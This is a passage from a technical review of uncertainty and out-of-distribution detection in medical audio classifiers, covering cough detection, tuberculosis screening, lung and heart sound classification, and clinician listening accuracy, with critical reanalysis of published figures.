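However, the OOD models missed more coughs. The ordinary network found all 802, while the confidence model missed 108 (86.5% recall) and the prototype model missed 77 (90.4%). The losses were larger when the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 750 Hz, which saves power and makes speech unintelligible. At that rate, Attri reports recall of 97.3% for the ordinary network, 73.1% for the confidence model and 83.9% for the prototype model. The OOD models were more accurate than the ordinary network only when at least about 15% of the sounds were unfamiliar.

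These figures also depend on an unusually good threshold. For each mix of sounds, Chen and colleagues picked the threshold that best separated familiar from unfamiliar clips in the test set itself. They explain that developers often have no representative unfamiliar sounds for choosing a threshold beforehand, but that same lack would prevent a real device from setting its threshold this way. They suggest using the 95th percentile of the familiar distances instead, but don't report how many coughs or noises it would reject.

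The task may also have been too easy. The coughs came from two collections and the speech from two others, so the network could have learned differences in recording conditions as well as in the sounds. After a perfect score on an earlier set of clips, Attri suspected that those clips had too little variety.

Attri also trained networks on 13 versions of the spectrograms at 750 Hz, changing settings such as the number of frequency bands. Scores for telling coughs from speech varied by about one percentage point, while the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar clips ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. Some of that range is due to chance, since networks trained on the same version could differ by several points. Still, a developer who tunes a cough detector only on familiar sounds may not notice a change that makes it worse at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

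### Adding a motion sensor

A cough shakes the chest, so a motion sensor can help where the sound is unclear. Chen, Barahona and colleagues first tried this in a preliminary analysis, *Robust Multimodal Cough and Speech Detection using Wearables*. The group's full study, Chen, Xiang and colleagues' *Robust Multimodal Cough Detection with Optimized Out-of-Distribution Detection for Wearables* (online in 2025, in print in 2026), used recordings from 12 healthy people aged 20 to 30. Each wore two microphones and a motion sensor on the chest while sitting, walking and running, and coughed, talked or made other sounds on request.

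The network learned to classify sounds as cough, speech, or "other", which included sneezes, laughs and groans. Its training data came from nine of the volunteers and a public collection with 15 more people. The remaining three volunteers supplied the test recordings. The researchers repeated this with six different test groups, choosing the last two after one of the first four had given unusually high accuracy. For unfamiliar sounds, they used the unlabeled parts of the test recordings, which were mostly background noise and silence.

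Unfamiliar audio made up about 340 minutes of the group's recordings, compared with 133 minutes of labeled sounds. If this is typical, the share of unfamiliar audio will far exceed the 10% at which the 2023 models began to perform better, though a simple loudness check could remove the silence.

To flag unfamiliar sounds, the system used a method called ViM, which finds the main directions in which the training representations vary and measures how much of a new representation lies outside them. It labeled flagged sounds "other". The final system's results, with 1.5-second windows, were:

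| Test sounds | Sampling rate | Accuracy | Cough F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 16 kHz | 91.6% | 0.875 |
| Half unfamiliar | 16 kHz | 90.1% | 0.755 |
| Familiar only | 750 Hz | 87.7% | 0.841 |
| Half unfamiliar | 750 Hz | 87.3% | 0.702 |

Accuracy barely changed when half the sounds were unfamiliar, because "other" counts as the right answer for background noise. But cough detection itself became noticeably worse, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

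The motion sensor helped mainly at low sampling rates. On familiar sounds at 16 kHz, with the same weighting of errors, the F1 score for coughs was 0.867 with or without it. It more clearly helped to detect unfamiliar sounds. The AUROC at 16 kHz rose from 0.76 for audio alone to 0.84 with motion data and extra training recordings, then to 0.86 when the researchers computed the ViM directions from coughs and speech only.

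However, with a threshold that kept 95% of familiar sounds, that last change raised the share of unfamiliar sounds the system accepted from 78% to 88%. An AUROC of 0.86 can sound good even when the usual 95% threshold accepts most unfamiliar sounds. The researchers instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score for coughs, apparently on test recordings. In one typical run at 16 kHz, adding OOD detection made the system lose 19% of the coughs.

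Sneezes were the most difficult sound. Even with OOD detection, the system labeled 60% of sneezes and 26% of laughs as coughs at 750 Hz. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in images, where a network can represent a new class almost exactly like a known one. The cough count could be badly wrong for a patient who sneezes often because of hay fever.

The volunteers coughed on request, and *Audio-IMU multimodal cough dataset using wearables* (2024), which describes the group's dataset, says the recordings were made in a controlled laboratory setting. The results therefore provide limited evidence about home use. In *CoughWatch*, an independent smartwatch project, Liaqat, Liaqat and colleagues found that existing cough detectors performed poorly on real-world watch recordings, and noted that developers often evaluate these detectors on laboratory data.

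### Distance from known coughs in SECURE-AI

In SECURE-AI, a preprint from October 2026, Solkhan and colleagues took a trained cough detector from the same laboratory, kept its weights fixed, and tested which scores could identify its mistakes. They split the Coswara recordings into two halves with the same share of coughs. They used one half to fit the temperature, the detection threshold and the distance reference, and the other, with 12,161 recordings, for testing. They don't report keeping each person's recordings in the same half, so some of the test coughs may come from people whose coughs helped build the reference.

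After temperature scaling and with a stricter cutoff, the detector reported 3,168 coughs in the test half, of which 1,899 were real and 1,269 were false alarms. It missed another 805 coughs. The researchers then measured each recording's Mahalanobis distance from the coughs the detector had correctly found in the first half.

False alarms were farther from the reference than real coughs, averaging 63.4 compared with 44.7, and distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.86. Among the 8,993 recordings the detector had labeled "not cough", missed coughs tended to be closer to the reference than true non-coughs, with an AUROC of 0.82.

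Rejecting the most distant detections, at a cutoff that kept 90% of the correct ones, raised precision from 59.9% to 79.5% but lowered recall from 70.2% to 63.2%. The researchers chose this cutoff using the labeled test recordings and describe it as an illustration, not a setting for a real device.

Raising the probability threshold to the stricter cut kept about 85% of the real coughs that the detector had been finding and removed 42% of its false alarms. A distance cutoff that kept 85% of the remaining coughs removed 76% of the remaining false alarms. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that distance adds information that the probability lacks.

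### Two results that are hard to reconcile

The results for Monte Carlo dropout are less convincing. Solkhan and colleagues found that total uncertainty averaged 0.451 for wrong labels and 0.571 for right ones, although a useful score should be higher for wrong labels. When they kept the half of the recordings with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.4%. But they report that calibrated confidence raised accuracy by over 11 points at the same coverage, which implies an accuracy of at least 89%.

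These two results can both hold only if dropout and ordinary confidence rank the recordings very differently. That seems unlikely, because the dropout passes almost always agreed and their average closely tracked the ordinary prediction. Temperature can't explain the difference, since it leaves the ranking unchanged with two classes.

The stricter cutoff can't explain it either. Based on the reported precision and recall, it corrected only about 917 false alarms. Even if all of these were among the 6,080 recordings in the retained half, accuracy there would have risen only from 60.4% to about 75%.

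The dropout analysis may have sorted the recordings in the wrong order. Accuracy was 60.4% on the half that was kept and 78.2% overall, so it must have been 96% on the other half. Keeping that half instead would have made dropout look excellent. However, a sorting mistake would not explain why the average uncertainty was lower for errors.

The dropout averages are also too high for the detector's confidence. Its mean confidence before scaling was about 94.7%, and two-class probabilities with that mean can't have an average entropy above 0.21, but both dropout averages are more than twice that. The uncertainty and confidence figures therefore seem to come from different sets of probabilities. Until someone reruns the analysis, it is weak evidence that dropout fails on coughs.

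### Why the threshold failed on new recordings

Solkhan and colleagues also tried to choose a distance threshold in advance. On the first half of the data, a threshold of 39.5 gave the best F1 score, 82.0%. On the test half, the same threshold gave an F1 score of 34.3%. Precision was still 88.6%, but recall was only 21.3%, because the threshold rejected about 70% of the real coughs the detector had found.

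The researchers treat this as evidence that thresholds don't transfer between distributions, "even between splits of the same dataset". But the two halves came from the same collection, so their sounds probably don't differ much. A more likely cause is that the researchers used the same coughs to build the reference and to choose the threshold.

Coughs that help build the reference are bound to look close to it. For the $n$ coughs used to calculate the mean and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average squared distance is

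$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, whatever the coughs sound like. The reference coughs had a mean distance of 30.8, which suggests about 950 features. New coughs from the same population will be farther away, because the covariance matrix has partly adapted to accidental patterns in the reference coughs. If the features follow a bell curve, the average squared distance of new coughs is roughly

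$$\frac{d\,n}{n-d}.$$

The test half had around 1,900 correct detections, and the first half probably supplied about as many reference coughs. With 950 features, the formula gives a squared distance of 1,900, or a distance of about 44. The measured mean distance on the test half was 44.7. Data reuse can therefore account for nearly all of the shift, even if the sounds did not change.

It also inflated the F1 score of 82%. That score came from comparing coughs used to build the reference with false alarms that were not, so the two groups looked farther apart than they would in new data.

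Developers can fix this problem fairly easily by building the reference from one group of coughs and setting the threshold on another. With 1,000 new, correctly detected coughs, they could set a 90% cutoff to within about two percentage points. Using fewer features would also reduce the gap between old and new coughs. Neither change would ensure that the threshold stays accurate with a new microphone or a different group of patients. The fitted temperature was 8.57 on Coswara and 3.62 on the environmental sounds in ESC-50, which is better evidence that settings can change from one collection to another.

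### What the errors sounded like

One person listened to 186 of the false alarms and 176 of the missed coughs and sorted them by sound. About 61% of the false alarms were speech: 35% were people saying letters, 16% people counting, and 10% other speech. Another 9% contained no sound.

Solkhan and colleagues conclude that short bursts of speech resemble coughs to the detector, and they recommend retraining it on more speech. The advice is sensible, but the 61% doesn't show that speech is especially likely to cause a false alarm. Coswara is a collection of breathing, coughs and voices, so a large share of its non-cough recordings are speech. If that share is also around 61%, speech causes false alarms no more often than other sounds do. The mix of sounds would also be different in a home where the television is on all day.

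The missed coughs were more varied. The largest group, at nearly 30%, were clear, ordinary coughs. Background noise obscured 27%, and 12% were too quiet.

The listener heard no cough in 12.5% of the supposed misses they checked, so in those cases the dataset's label was probably wrong and the detector right. If the same proportion held for all 805 missed coughs, about 100 would not be errors. A second listener might have disagreed about some of these recordings, but nobody measured how often two listeners would agree.

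The researchers also compared the scores for each type of error. Counting, letters and silence had low uncertainty under dropout but were far from the reference, so only the distance score flagged them. For muffled or noisy coughs, the researchers report higher data uncertainty and lower calibrated confidence. They conclude that a detector needs both kinds of score, which agrees with the theory that ambiguous and unfamiliar recordings require different scores. However, the evidence for muffled coughs is mixed, because the researchers also report that missed coughs as a whole had lower data uncertainty than true non-coughs. The doubts about the dropout figures apply here too.

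### Reviewing flagged sounds instead of discarding them

None of these systems sends a flagged sound to a person. *Researchers Help AI Express Uncertainty to Improve Health Monitoring Tech*, NC State's announcement of the 2023 study, describes a longer-term plan in which people would tell the detector whether unfamiliar sounds were coughs, so that it could keep learning. The experiments didn't include this form of review.

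At the 90% cutoff in SECURE-AI, the system flags 1,019 detections, of which 829 are false alarms and 190 are real coughs. A reviewer who judged all of them correctly would restore the 190 coughs without bringing back any false alarms.

| What happens to the distant detections | Recordings reviewed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps them | 0 | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| The system discards them | 0 | 79.5% | 63.2% |
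| A perfect listener checks them | 1,019 | 81.2% | 70.2% |

The listener could also check recordings that the detector labeled "not cough" but that lie close to the reference. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 means that the closest 1,200 or so recordings would contain about 400 of the 805 missed coughs. Finding those would raise recall to about 85%. Listeners would make some mistakes, but coughs are among the easier body sounds to recognize, so the estimate is probably close for clear recordings.

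Reducing the sampling rate to protect privacy could make human review harder. Chen and colleagues found that speech recognition got nearly every word wrong at 750 Hz, but none of the experiments tested whether a person can still recognize a cough at that rate. A device could keep audio at a higher rate only for flagged sounds, but many of those would be speech, so the reviewer would hear the conversations that the low rate was meant to hide.

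The experiments also didn't monitor any patients. Solkhan and colleagues used public recordings. They built two wearable prototypes for under $100 each, but estimate that the batteries last 4 to 10 hours, too short for a 24-hour count. Chen and colleagues tested their wearable system only on healthy people and say it still needs validation in patients with asthma and chronic lung disease. Such patients may cough more weakly or wheeze between coughs. If a detector discards those sounds as unfamiliar, it could undercount coughs most in the sickest patients.

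## Experiments on disease classification from coughs, lung sounds and heart sounds

When a disease classifier abstains, the patient would often need a laboratory test or a scan, because a second listener helps much less with identifying disease than with detecting coughs.

### Tuberculosis from coughs

*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, by Kafentzis and Selisios, used 9,772 half-second coughs from 1,105 adults at clinics in seven countries. All the adults had had a new or worsening cough for at least two weeks, and 295 had tuberculosis. The researchers kept each person's coughs together, so no model was tested on someone whose coughs were in its training data.

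Keeping each person's coughs in either the training or the test data, but not both, probably matters a great deal. The paper cites a 2024 study by Rajasekar and colleagues that reported 98% sensitivity and 96% specificity on the same 9,772 coughs, but its single split may have put one person's coughs in both sets. With people kept separate, the paper's cough-only models had an AUROC of 0.70. Without the option to defer, they identified 63% to 69% of the people with tuberculosis and correctly ruled it out in 58% to 62% of the others. The two studies also used different models, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

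The researchers then used conformal prediction to defer everyone whose prediction set contained both labels. They tried logistic regression and a model built from decision trees, with and without clinical data such as age, weight, fever and earlier tuberculosis.

| Data | Allowed error | People decided | Correct among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | 10% | 56–57% | 74–78% |
| Cough only | 5% | 36–40% | 83–84% |
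| Cough and clinical data | 10% | 68–69% | 80–84% |
| Cough and clinical data | 5% | 48–49% | 90–92% |

Fewer than 90% of the system's decisions are correct because the 10% error limit is a share of all 1,105 people, including those deferred, while all the errors (about 110) are among the people it classified. For the cough-only logistic regression, this implies an accuracy of about 82% on the cases it decided.

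The reported accuracy is lower still, at 78% for logistic regression and 74% for the decision trees, probably because the study scored a different label from the one in the prediction set. It labeled a person positive if their probability was above a separate threshold, which averaged 0.30. If the conformal rule included "tuberculosis" in the set only at 0.35 or above, for example, someone with a probability of 0.32 would get the set {no tuberculosis} but still be labeled positive. A clinic that acted on the label in the set would probably see an accuracy closer to 82%.

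Classifying everyone as healthy would also have been correct 73% of the time. All 110 errors could fall on the 295 people with tuberculosis, affecting 37% of them, and the guarantee would still hold.

The results for the deferred group suggest that the true number may not be far below that. The cut gave the correct label to only 42% or 43% of deferred people, which is worse than a coin toss. This would make sense if nearly all of them had probabilities above 0.30. The cut would then have labeled nearly all of them positive, and its accuracy would have been about the share who had tuberculosis. In that case, the system deferred about 200 of the 295 people with tuberculosis and decided the other 90 or so itself. A model this weak rarely gives a high probability of tuberculosis, so it probably released most of those 90. The study doesn't report the count, and this estimate could be off by a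 few dozen people.

A clinic that tested only the deferred people would avoid more than half of its sputum tests but might miss nearly a third of its tuberculosis cases. Calibrating separately on people with tuberculosis would limit missed cases directly. At an allowed error of 10%, about 30 of the 295 people with tuberculosis would get a prediction set without the correct label, but the system would have to defer many more people.

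Adding clinical data raised the AUROC to about 0.80 and reduced the share of people deferred at a 10% allowed error from about 44% to 32%. However, the study didn't test a model with clinical data alone, so it is unclear how much the cough recordings added to what a short questionnaire could predict.

All these results come from people drawn at random from the same seven countries, so the guarantee may not hold at a new clinic with different phones or a different prevalence.

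### Lung sounds from another stethoscope

In 2021, Park and colleagues ran an early test of whether distance and energy scores could detect unfamiliar lung sounds. Their model sorted recordings into normal breathing, wheezes, crackles, or both wheezes and crackles. The recordings came from a public collection of 6,898 sounds captured with several microphones and stethoscopes.

They used two sets of unfamiliar recordings. One contained clips from YouTube, including breathing, coughing and wheezing. The other contained 336 lung sounds from a different electronic stethoscope, and the model's accuracy on these fell to 2.1%. Besides Mahalanobis distance and energy, they tested a method based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features respond together in each layer of the network. The method flags a recording when these values fall outside the range found in training. Each method's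 cutoff kept 95% of familiar recordings.

| Score | YouTube clips flagged (AUROC) | Other stethoscope flagged (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 98% (0.99) | 46% (0.86) |
| Gram matrices | 97% (0.99) | 42% (0.84) |
| Energy | 8% (0.57) | 7% (0.61) |

The energy score was nearly useless here, since the same cutoff flags 5% of familiar recordings anyway. Park and colleagues used it without the extra training on outliers that had greatly improved it on photographs. They tested only one network, so the result doesn't show that the score fails on lung sounds in general, but it is a good reason to test the score before relying on it.

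The distance score worked very well on the YouTube clips, but the recordings from the other stethoscope are a more important test, because a clinic is more likely to buy a new stethoscope than to classify YouTube clips. The score accepted about 183 of those 336 recordings (54%). The model had labeled only about seven of the 336 correctly. Even if all seven were among the 183 accepted, the model would have been less than 4% accurate after abstaining on nearly half of the recordings.

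The flags would be much more useful as an alarm for the whole clinic. A clinic should expect two or three flags among the first 50 recordings from a new stethoscope if nothing has changed. With these recordings it would see about 23, which is far too many to be chance. The sensible response would be to stop using the classifier on that device instead of reviewing the flagged recordings one by one.

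Park and colleagues also studied how people react to such a warning. They recruited 192 members of the public online and showed them invented results for skin images, lung sounds and movement data. Each person judged 24 results, half of which came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 based on how familiar the input was. Participants said how much they trusted each result and whether they would act on it, for example by seeing a doctor.

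High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it. For audio, the effect on trust was moderate (0.38 on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large), but the effect on medical decisions was smaller (0.17). People also learned to predict roughly which recordings would get a high score, though less well than they did for images.

The name "confidence score" is a problem because the score measures how familiar the input is. Park and colleagues scaled it so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more. But the lung-sound model mislabeled more than a fifth of familiar recordings, so many wrong results would come with a score of 90 or more. The experiment couldn't show how much harm this might do, because suitable inputs always had high scores and unsuitable inputs always had low ones. The researchers suggest assigning scores at random in a future study. Another limitation is that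 the participants knew the recordings weren't their own.

### The "unknown" label in heart recordings

The 2022 PhysioNet Challenge data, unlike the cough and lung collections, include an "unknown" label for patients the physiologist couldn't decide about. Several teams have tried to make their classifiers reproduce this label.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what the label means. Wang, Fan and colleagues, in *Beat-wise Uncertainty Learning for Murmur Detection in Heart Sounds*, attribute it partly to noise and partly to ambiguous sounds caused by a badly placed stethoscope or by breathing. De Simone, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for On-the-Edge Murmur Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, describe it as a sign of poor signal quality. Reyna and colleagues report that one physiologist made all the murmur annotations, so it is unknown whether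 a second listener would have been unsure about the same patients.

The Challenge ranked murmur classifiers by a weighted accuracy, which Reyna and colleagues define as

$$s = \frac{5\,m_{PP} + 3\,m_{UU} + m_{AA}}{5\,n_P + 3\,n_U + n_A}.$$

Here $m_{PP}$, $m_{UU}$ and $m_{AA}$ are the numbers of patients that both the classifier and the physiologist labelled "present", "unknown" and "absent", and $n_P$, $n_U$ and $n_A$ are the total numbers of patients the physiologist gave each label. The hidden test set had 99 "present", 35 "unknown" and 343 "absent" patients, so a perfect classifier would earn 495 + 105 + 343 = 943 points. Calling every patient "present" earns 495 points, for a score of 0.525.

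To maximize this score, a classifier should choose the label with the largest value among $5p_P$ ("present"), $3p_U$ ("unknown") and $p_A$ ("absent"), where each $p$ is the probability that the physiologist chose that label. If the probabilities are 10%, 25% and 65%, the values are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.65, so the best answer is "unknown". If they are 48%, 4% and 48%, the values are 2.40, 0.12 and 0.48, so the best answer is "present", even though "absent" is equally likely. The score therefore gives credit for predicting that the physiologist was unsure, but none for reporting the classifier's own uncertainty.

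### What the Challenge charges for a review

The Challenge had a second measure, which puts a price on sending patients to an expert. It refers patients labeled "present" or "unknown" and releases the rest. If $x$ is the share of patients referred, $a$ the share who are referred and have an abnormal heart, and $b$ the share who have an abnormal heart but aren't referred, the average cost per patient in dollars is

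$$C = 10 + \big(25 + 397x - 1718x^2 + 11296x^4\big) + 10{,}000\,a + 50{,}000\,b.$$

The $10 is the cost of the algorithm, and the bracketed expression is the cost of the experts. The last two terms are the costs of treatment and of the harm from missed or delayed treatment. Expert time is cheap until the experts run out of room for more patients, and then it becomes very expensive. An expert screening costs $1,000 on average if the experts see half of the patients and $10,000 if they see everyone.

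Suppose a program screens 1,000 children, 480 of whom have an abnormal heart, close to the share in the Challenge data. The classifier refers 400 children, including 300 with an abnormal heart. Its developers then add an abstention rule that sends another 100 children to the experts, and 40 of these children have an abnormal heart.

| | 400 referred | 500 referred |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
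| Expert screening | $198,000 | $500,000 |
| Treatment | $3,000,000 | $3,400,000 |
| Missed or delayed treatment | $9,000,000 | $7,000,000 |
| Average per child | $12,208 | $10,910 |

The extra reviews cost about $302,000. Each abnormal heart they find saves $40,000, because treatment costs $10,000 and a missed case costs $50,000. The rule therefore saves money overall if at least eight of the 100 children have an abnormal heart.

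The worked example of Chow's rule used a fixed cost for each review, but here the cost depends on how busy the experts are. With 25% of patients referred, one more review costs about $240 and is worthwhile if the chance of an abnormal heart is above 0.6%. With 50% referred, it costs about $4,300 and the chance must be above 11%. With 75% referred, the chance must be above 42%. The same recording might therefore be worth reviewing on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The formula also assumes that experts never miss an abnormal heart, which makes deferral look better than it would be in practice.

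"Present" and "unknown" have the same consequence in this formula, so distinguishing them does not improve a classifier's score. The organizers had considered a different version, described in the Challenge forum post *2022 - Proposed metric*, in which a classifier could send a patient to a general practitioner or, for unknown cases, straight to a specialist at a higher price. That version would have been closer to a real choice between kinds of review.

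A classifier that copied the physiologist perfectly would still leave many sick children without a referral. In the full dataset, 27% of patients had a murmur label of "present" or "unknown", but 48% had an abnormal outcome after a full examination that included an ultrasound scan. At least 21% of all patients therefore had an abnormal outcome and a murmur label of "absent". An abstention rule trained to imitate the physiologist would have no basis for flagging them.

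### Learning "unknown" or inferring it from uncertainty

In 2022, two teams tried to infer "unknown" from uncertainty instead of treating it as a third class. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Murmur Detection in Heart Sounds via Tandem Learning*, by Bondareva, Xia and colleagues, compared the two approaches. Their three-class network learned all the labels at once. Their "tandem" system first used a classifier to pick out unknown recordings, then a network to choose between murmur and no murmur. The second network made 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and the system changed the output to "unknown" if the results varied too much.

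| | Three-class network | Tandem system |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" cases found | 3% | 23% |
| Murmurs found | 87% | 63% |
| Normal cases found | 42% | 57% |
| Challenge score in cross-validation | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The tandem system found more of the unknown cases but scored lower. The training data had 68 patients labeled "unknown", 179 with a murmur and 695 without, so the system correctly identified about 14 more unknown cases and 104 more normal ones, but missed about 43 more murmurs. Under the Challenge's weights, the additional unknown and normal cases added 146 points, and the missed murmurs subtracted 215.

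The comparison doesn't show how well uncertainty alone would have worked, because the separate classifier in the first step was trained on the physiologist's labels to recognize "unknown" cases. Either step could have produced most of the improvement from 3% to 23%. The estimate is also rough, since each of the ten test groups had only about seven unknown patients.

On the hidden test set, the tandem system scored 0.374 and ranked last among 40 teams. Labelling every patient "present" would have scored 0.525. Bondareva and colleagues suspect that the hidden validation and test sets differed, but their system may also have been tuned too closely to the training data.

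Wang and colleagues relied more fully on uncertainty. Their system first detects heartbeats and uses model uncertainty to drop stretches too noisy to contain a recognizable beat. It then passes the five clearest beats to a second network, trained only on the classes "present" and "absent", and outputs "unknown" when that network's data uncertainty is high. This design distinguishes noise from ambiguity, which a single "unknown" class cannot do.

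The uncertainty score separated "unknown" from the other labels with an AUROC of 0.825 on patients held out from training. But the F1 score was only 0.26, partly because unknown cases are so rare that even a fairly good ranking produces many false flags. The held-out group probably contained about seven unknown patients, so both numbers could easily change with a different group.

The system's weighted accuracy was 0.736 on the training set, 0.609 on the hidden validation set and 0.601 on the hidden test set. The training score partly reflects patients the networks had trained on. The test score is a modest improvement on the 0.525 from labelling every patient "present". The system looks better on the cost measure, at $12,126 per patient compared with about $15,083 for referring every patient in the test set.

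The team also entered a classifier for abnormal hearts, which had a cost of $15,083 and a weighted accuracy of 0.837. Labeling all 477 test patients abnormal would give exactly the same numbers, so this classifier almost certainly referred everyone. Its weighted accuracy looks good because an abnormal case counts five times as much as a normal one. Bondareva and colleagues' version had a cost of $18,754, more than sending every child to an expert.

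Later work on these recordings used uncertainty mainly to check or adjust a classifier's confidence. In *Intelligent Cardiac Auscultation for Murmur Detection via Parallel-Attentive Models with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Pang and colleagues combined dropout with temperature scaling and reported a weighted accuracy of 79.8%. According to De Simone and colleagues, this halved the calibration error. They also cite a 2023 study by Elola and colleagues in which uncertainty was consistently higher for patients the model misclassified. Such a score could support abstention, but neither result shows how many patients a clinic would have to defer.

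### A murmur detector small enough for a stethoscope

De Simone and colleagues designed their three networks for places without reliable internet access, where the stethoscope would have to run the classifier itself. The smallest has about 23,000 parameters, a hundredth as many as the largest. All three correctly classified about 91% of the 442 test patients with a definite label, while labelling every patient normal would have been correct for 78%.

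The software cuts each recording into two-second windows and labels every window. A recording site on the chest counts as positive if enough windows contain a murmur, and a patient counts as positive if any site does. For each window, the network makes ten passes with dropout, and the software calculates a confidence score:

$$\text{CS} = \tfrac12(1-E) + \tfrac12(1-4v).$$

$E$ is the average entropy over the passes, and $v$ is the variance of the ten labels (0 or 1). The software drops windows that score below 0.8. If one pass in ten disagrees, $v$ is 0.09, and the score reaches 0.8 only if the entropy is below 0.04, which is unlikely when the passes disagree. In practice, the software therefore keeps a window only when all ten passes agree and the entropy is at most 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the chosen label.

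This removed about 20% of the windows and left ten recording sites with no usable ones, but the system still labelled every patient, so patient-level coverage was 100%.

The abstract reports a 3% gain in sensitivity, which applies only to the smallest network:

| Network | Murmurs found before, of 99 | Murmurs found after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 79 | 82 | 19 | 21 |
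| Baseline | 78 | 79 | 19 | 19 |
| Heavy | 80 | 75 | 23 | 17 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages. The paper appears to swap precision and recall in one row for the Baseline network, because its stated recall of 80.61% isn't possible with 99 patients.)

Detecting three more murmurs out of 99 could easily be chance, especially as the largest network detected five fewer. Dropping windows may not explain the gain either, because the software also lowered the share of murmur windows needed for a positive result from 40% to 20% when fewer than 60% of a site's windows were confident. A lower threshold tends to find more murmurs and raise more false alarms, as happened in the smallest network. Testing the two changes separately would show the effect of each.

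These accuracy figures exclude the 35 test patients labeled "unknown". The researchers found that these patients had a significantly smaller share of confident windows than the other patients with the smallest and largest networks, but not with the middle one. This is some evidence that low confidence reflects the same problems the physiologist noticed. The next step would be to set a minimum share of confident windows for each patient and report how many patients fall below it.

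Running the method on a stethoscope could also be slow. After compression, the smallest network needs an estimated 121 milliseconds per window on a mid-range chip, so ten passes would take about 1.2 seconds. Because a new window starts every second, the chip would fall behind unless it finished the analysis after the recording. The researchers estimated these times with an online tool and haven't yet tested a device. They also didn't report how the confidence rule performs after compression. Compression by itself reduced the number of murmurs found from 79 to 77.

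### Comparing the recordings that the systems set aside

The deferred or discarded recordings differ enough between these experiments that their results can't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

| Experiment | What the system sets aside | Likely reason | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* | People with both labels in their set | Ambiguous | 56–57% with coughs alone, 68–69% with clinical data, at a 10% allowed error |
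| Park and colleagues | Recordings with unusual features | Unfamiliar | 95% of familiar recordings by design, 54% from the other stethoscope |
| Bondareva and colleagues | Patients labeled "unknown" | Ambiguous or noisy | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Noisy beats, and patients labeled "unknown" | Noisy, then ambiguous | Not reported |
| De Simone and colleagues | Two-second windows | Ambiguous or noisy | About 80% of windows, 100% of patients |

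Only the tuberculosis study reports both how many people the system classified and how often it was right about them. A clinic would need both numbers to plan its reviews. However, the study's method detects only ambiguous recordings, while the lung-sound experiment's method detects only unfamiliar ones, and that experiment doesn't report accuracy after abstention. A classifier moved to a new clinic would encounter both kinds of recordings.

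The heart recordings would allow a more useful test than any of these, because Reyna and colleagues published both the physiologist's murmur labels and the full examination outcomes for 942 cases. Researchers could defer the patients the classifier is least certain about and check whether they have abnormal hearts more often than the rest. This would show whether deferral finds sick children, which cannot be learned from agreement with one listener's "unknown" label.

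## Studies of the people who review the recordings

Deferral helps only if the reviewer does better than the classifier on the deferred recordings, but most listening studies report average accuracy over a whole set of sounds. If a specialist labels 80% of a set of lung sounds correctly and a classifier defers 20% of the same set, the specialist could be wrong about every deferred recording.

### How well clinicians label lung sounds

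In *Respiratory sound classification for crackles, wheezes, and rhonchi in the clinical field*, Kim, Hyon and colleagues (2021) tested 70 medical students and doctors at four teaching hospitals. The listeners sorted recordings into normal breathing, crackles, wheezes and rhonchi (low-pitched, snore-like sounds usually caused by mucus in the airways). The abstract gives overall accuracies of 60.3% for students, 53.4% for interns, 68.8% for residents and 80.1% for fellows, the most senior group. The results section gives slightly different figures (59.6%, 56.6%, 68.3% and 84.0%) without explanation, but the ranking is the same.

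| Listeners | Normal | Crackles | Wheezes | Rhonchi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 students | 67.1% | 62.9% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| 11 interns | 75.7% | 72.3% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| 23 residents | 73.2% | 76.0% | 57.4% | 37.1% |
| 11 fellows | 87.7% | 90.3% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the rhonchi right, so the interns must have been systematically mislabeling them, perhaps as wheezes. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Melbye in which 12 physicians disagreed widely about these sounds but agreed more when the categories were simpler. A reviewer who only has to decide whether a recording is normal may therefore be more reliable than the table suggests.

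Kim and colleagues also built a classifier, but it worked in two steps, so its published accuracy of about 86% for each step isn't comparable with the listeners' scores. The first step recognized 91% of normal sounds and 80% of abnormal ones, and the second identified 85% of crackles, 93% of wheezes and 71% of rhonchi. If the first step detected all three abnormal types equally well, the classifier's average accuracy over the four kinds of sound would be about 73%. Fellows averaged 82%, residents 61%, students 57% and interns 51%. On this rough estimate, only the fellows would score higher than the classifier.

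The test may also have left out the most difficult recordings. Three lung specialists evaluated 2,840 recordings, but the final database has only 1,918. If the missing third included sounds the specialists found unclear, the listeners never heard the kind of recording a classifier is most likely to defer.

### A listening test for COVID-19

Doctors learn to hear crackles, but *Evaluating Listening Performance for COVID-19 Detection by Clinicians and Machine Learning* (Han, Montagna and colleagues, 2023) tested the harder task of detecting COVID-19 by ear. Thirty-six clinicians listened to phone recordings from 24 people, 12 of whom had reported a positive COVID-19 test. Each recording lasted about 20 seconds and contained breathing, coughing and speech. The clinicians didn't know the test results, ages or medical histories. They answered yes or no to whether each person had COVID-19 and rated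 their certainty from 1 to 10.

The best doctor got 17 of the 24 right (71%), and the researchers' model got 19 (79%). The 36 doctors averaged 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If every doctor had been guessing, there would still have been a 69% chance that at least one of them got 17 or more right, so the best score is weak evidence that this doctor could hear the disease. The model's 79% probably also overstates its accuracy, since on a larger test with 200 people it had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 69%.

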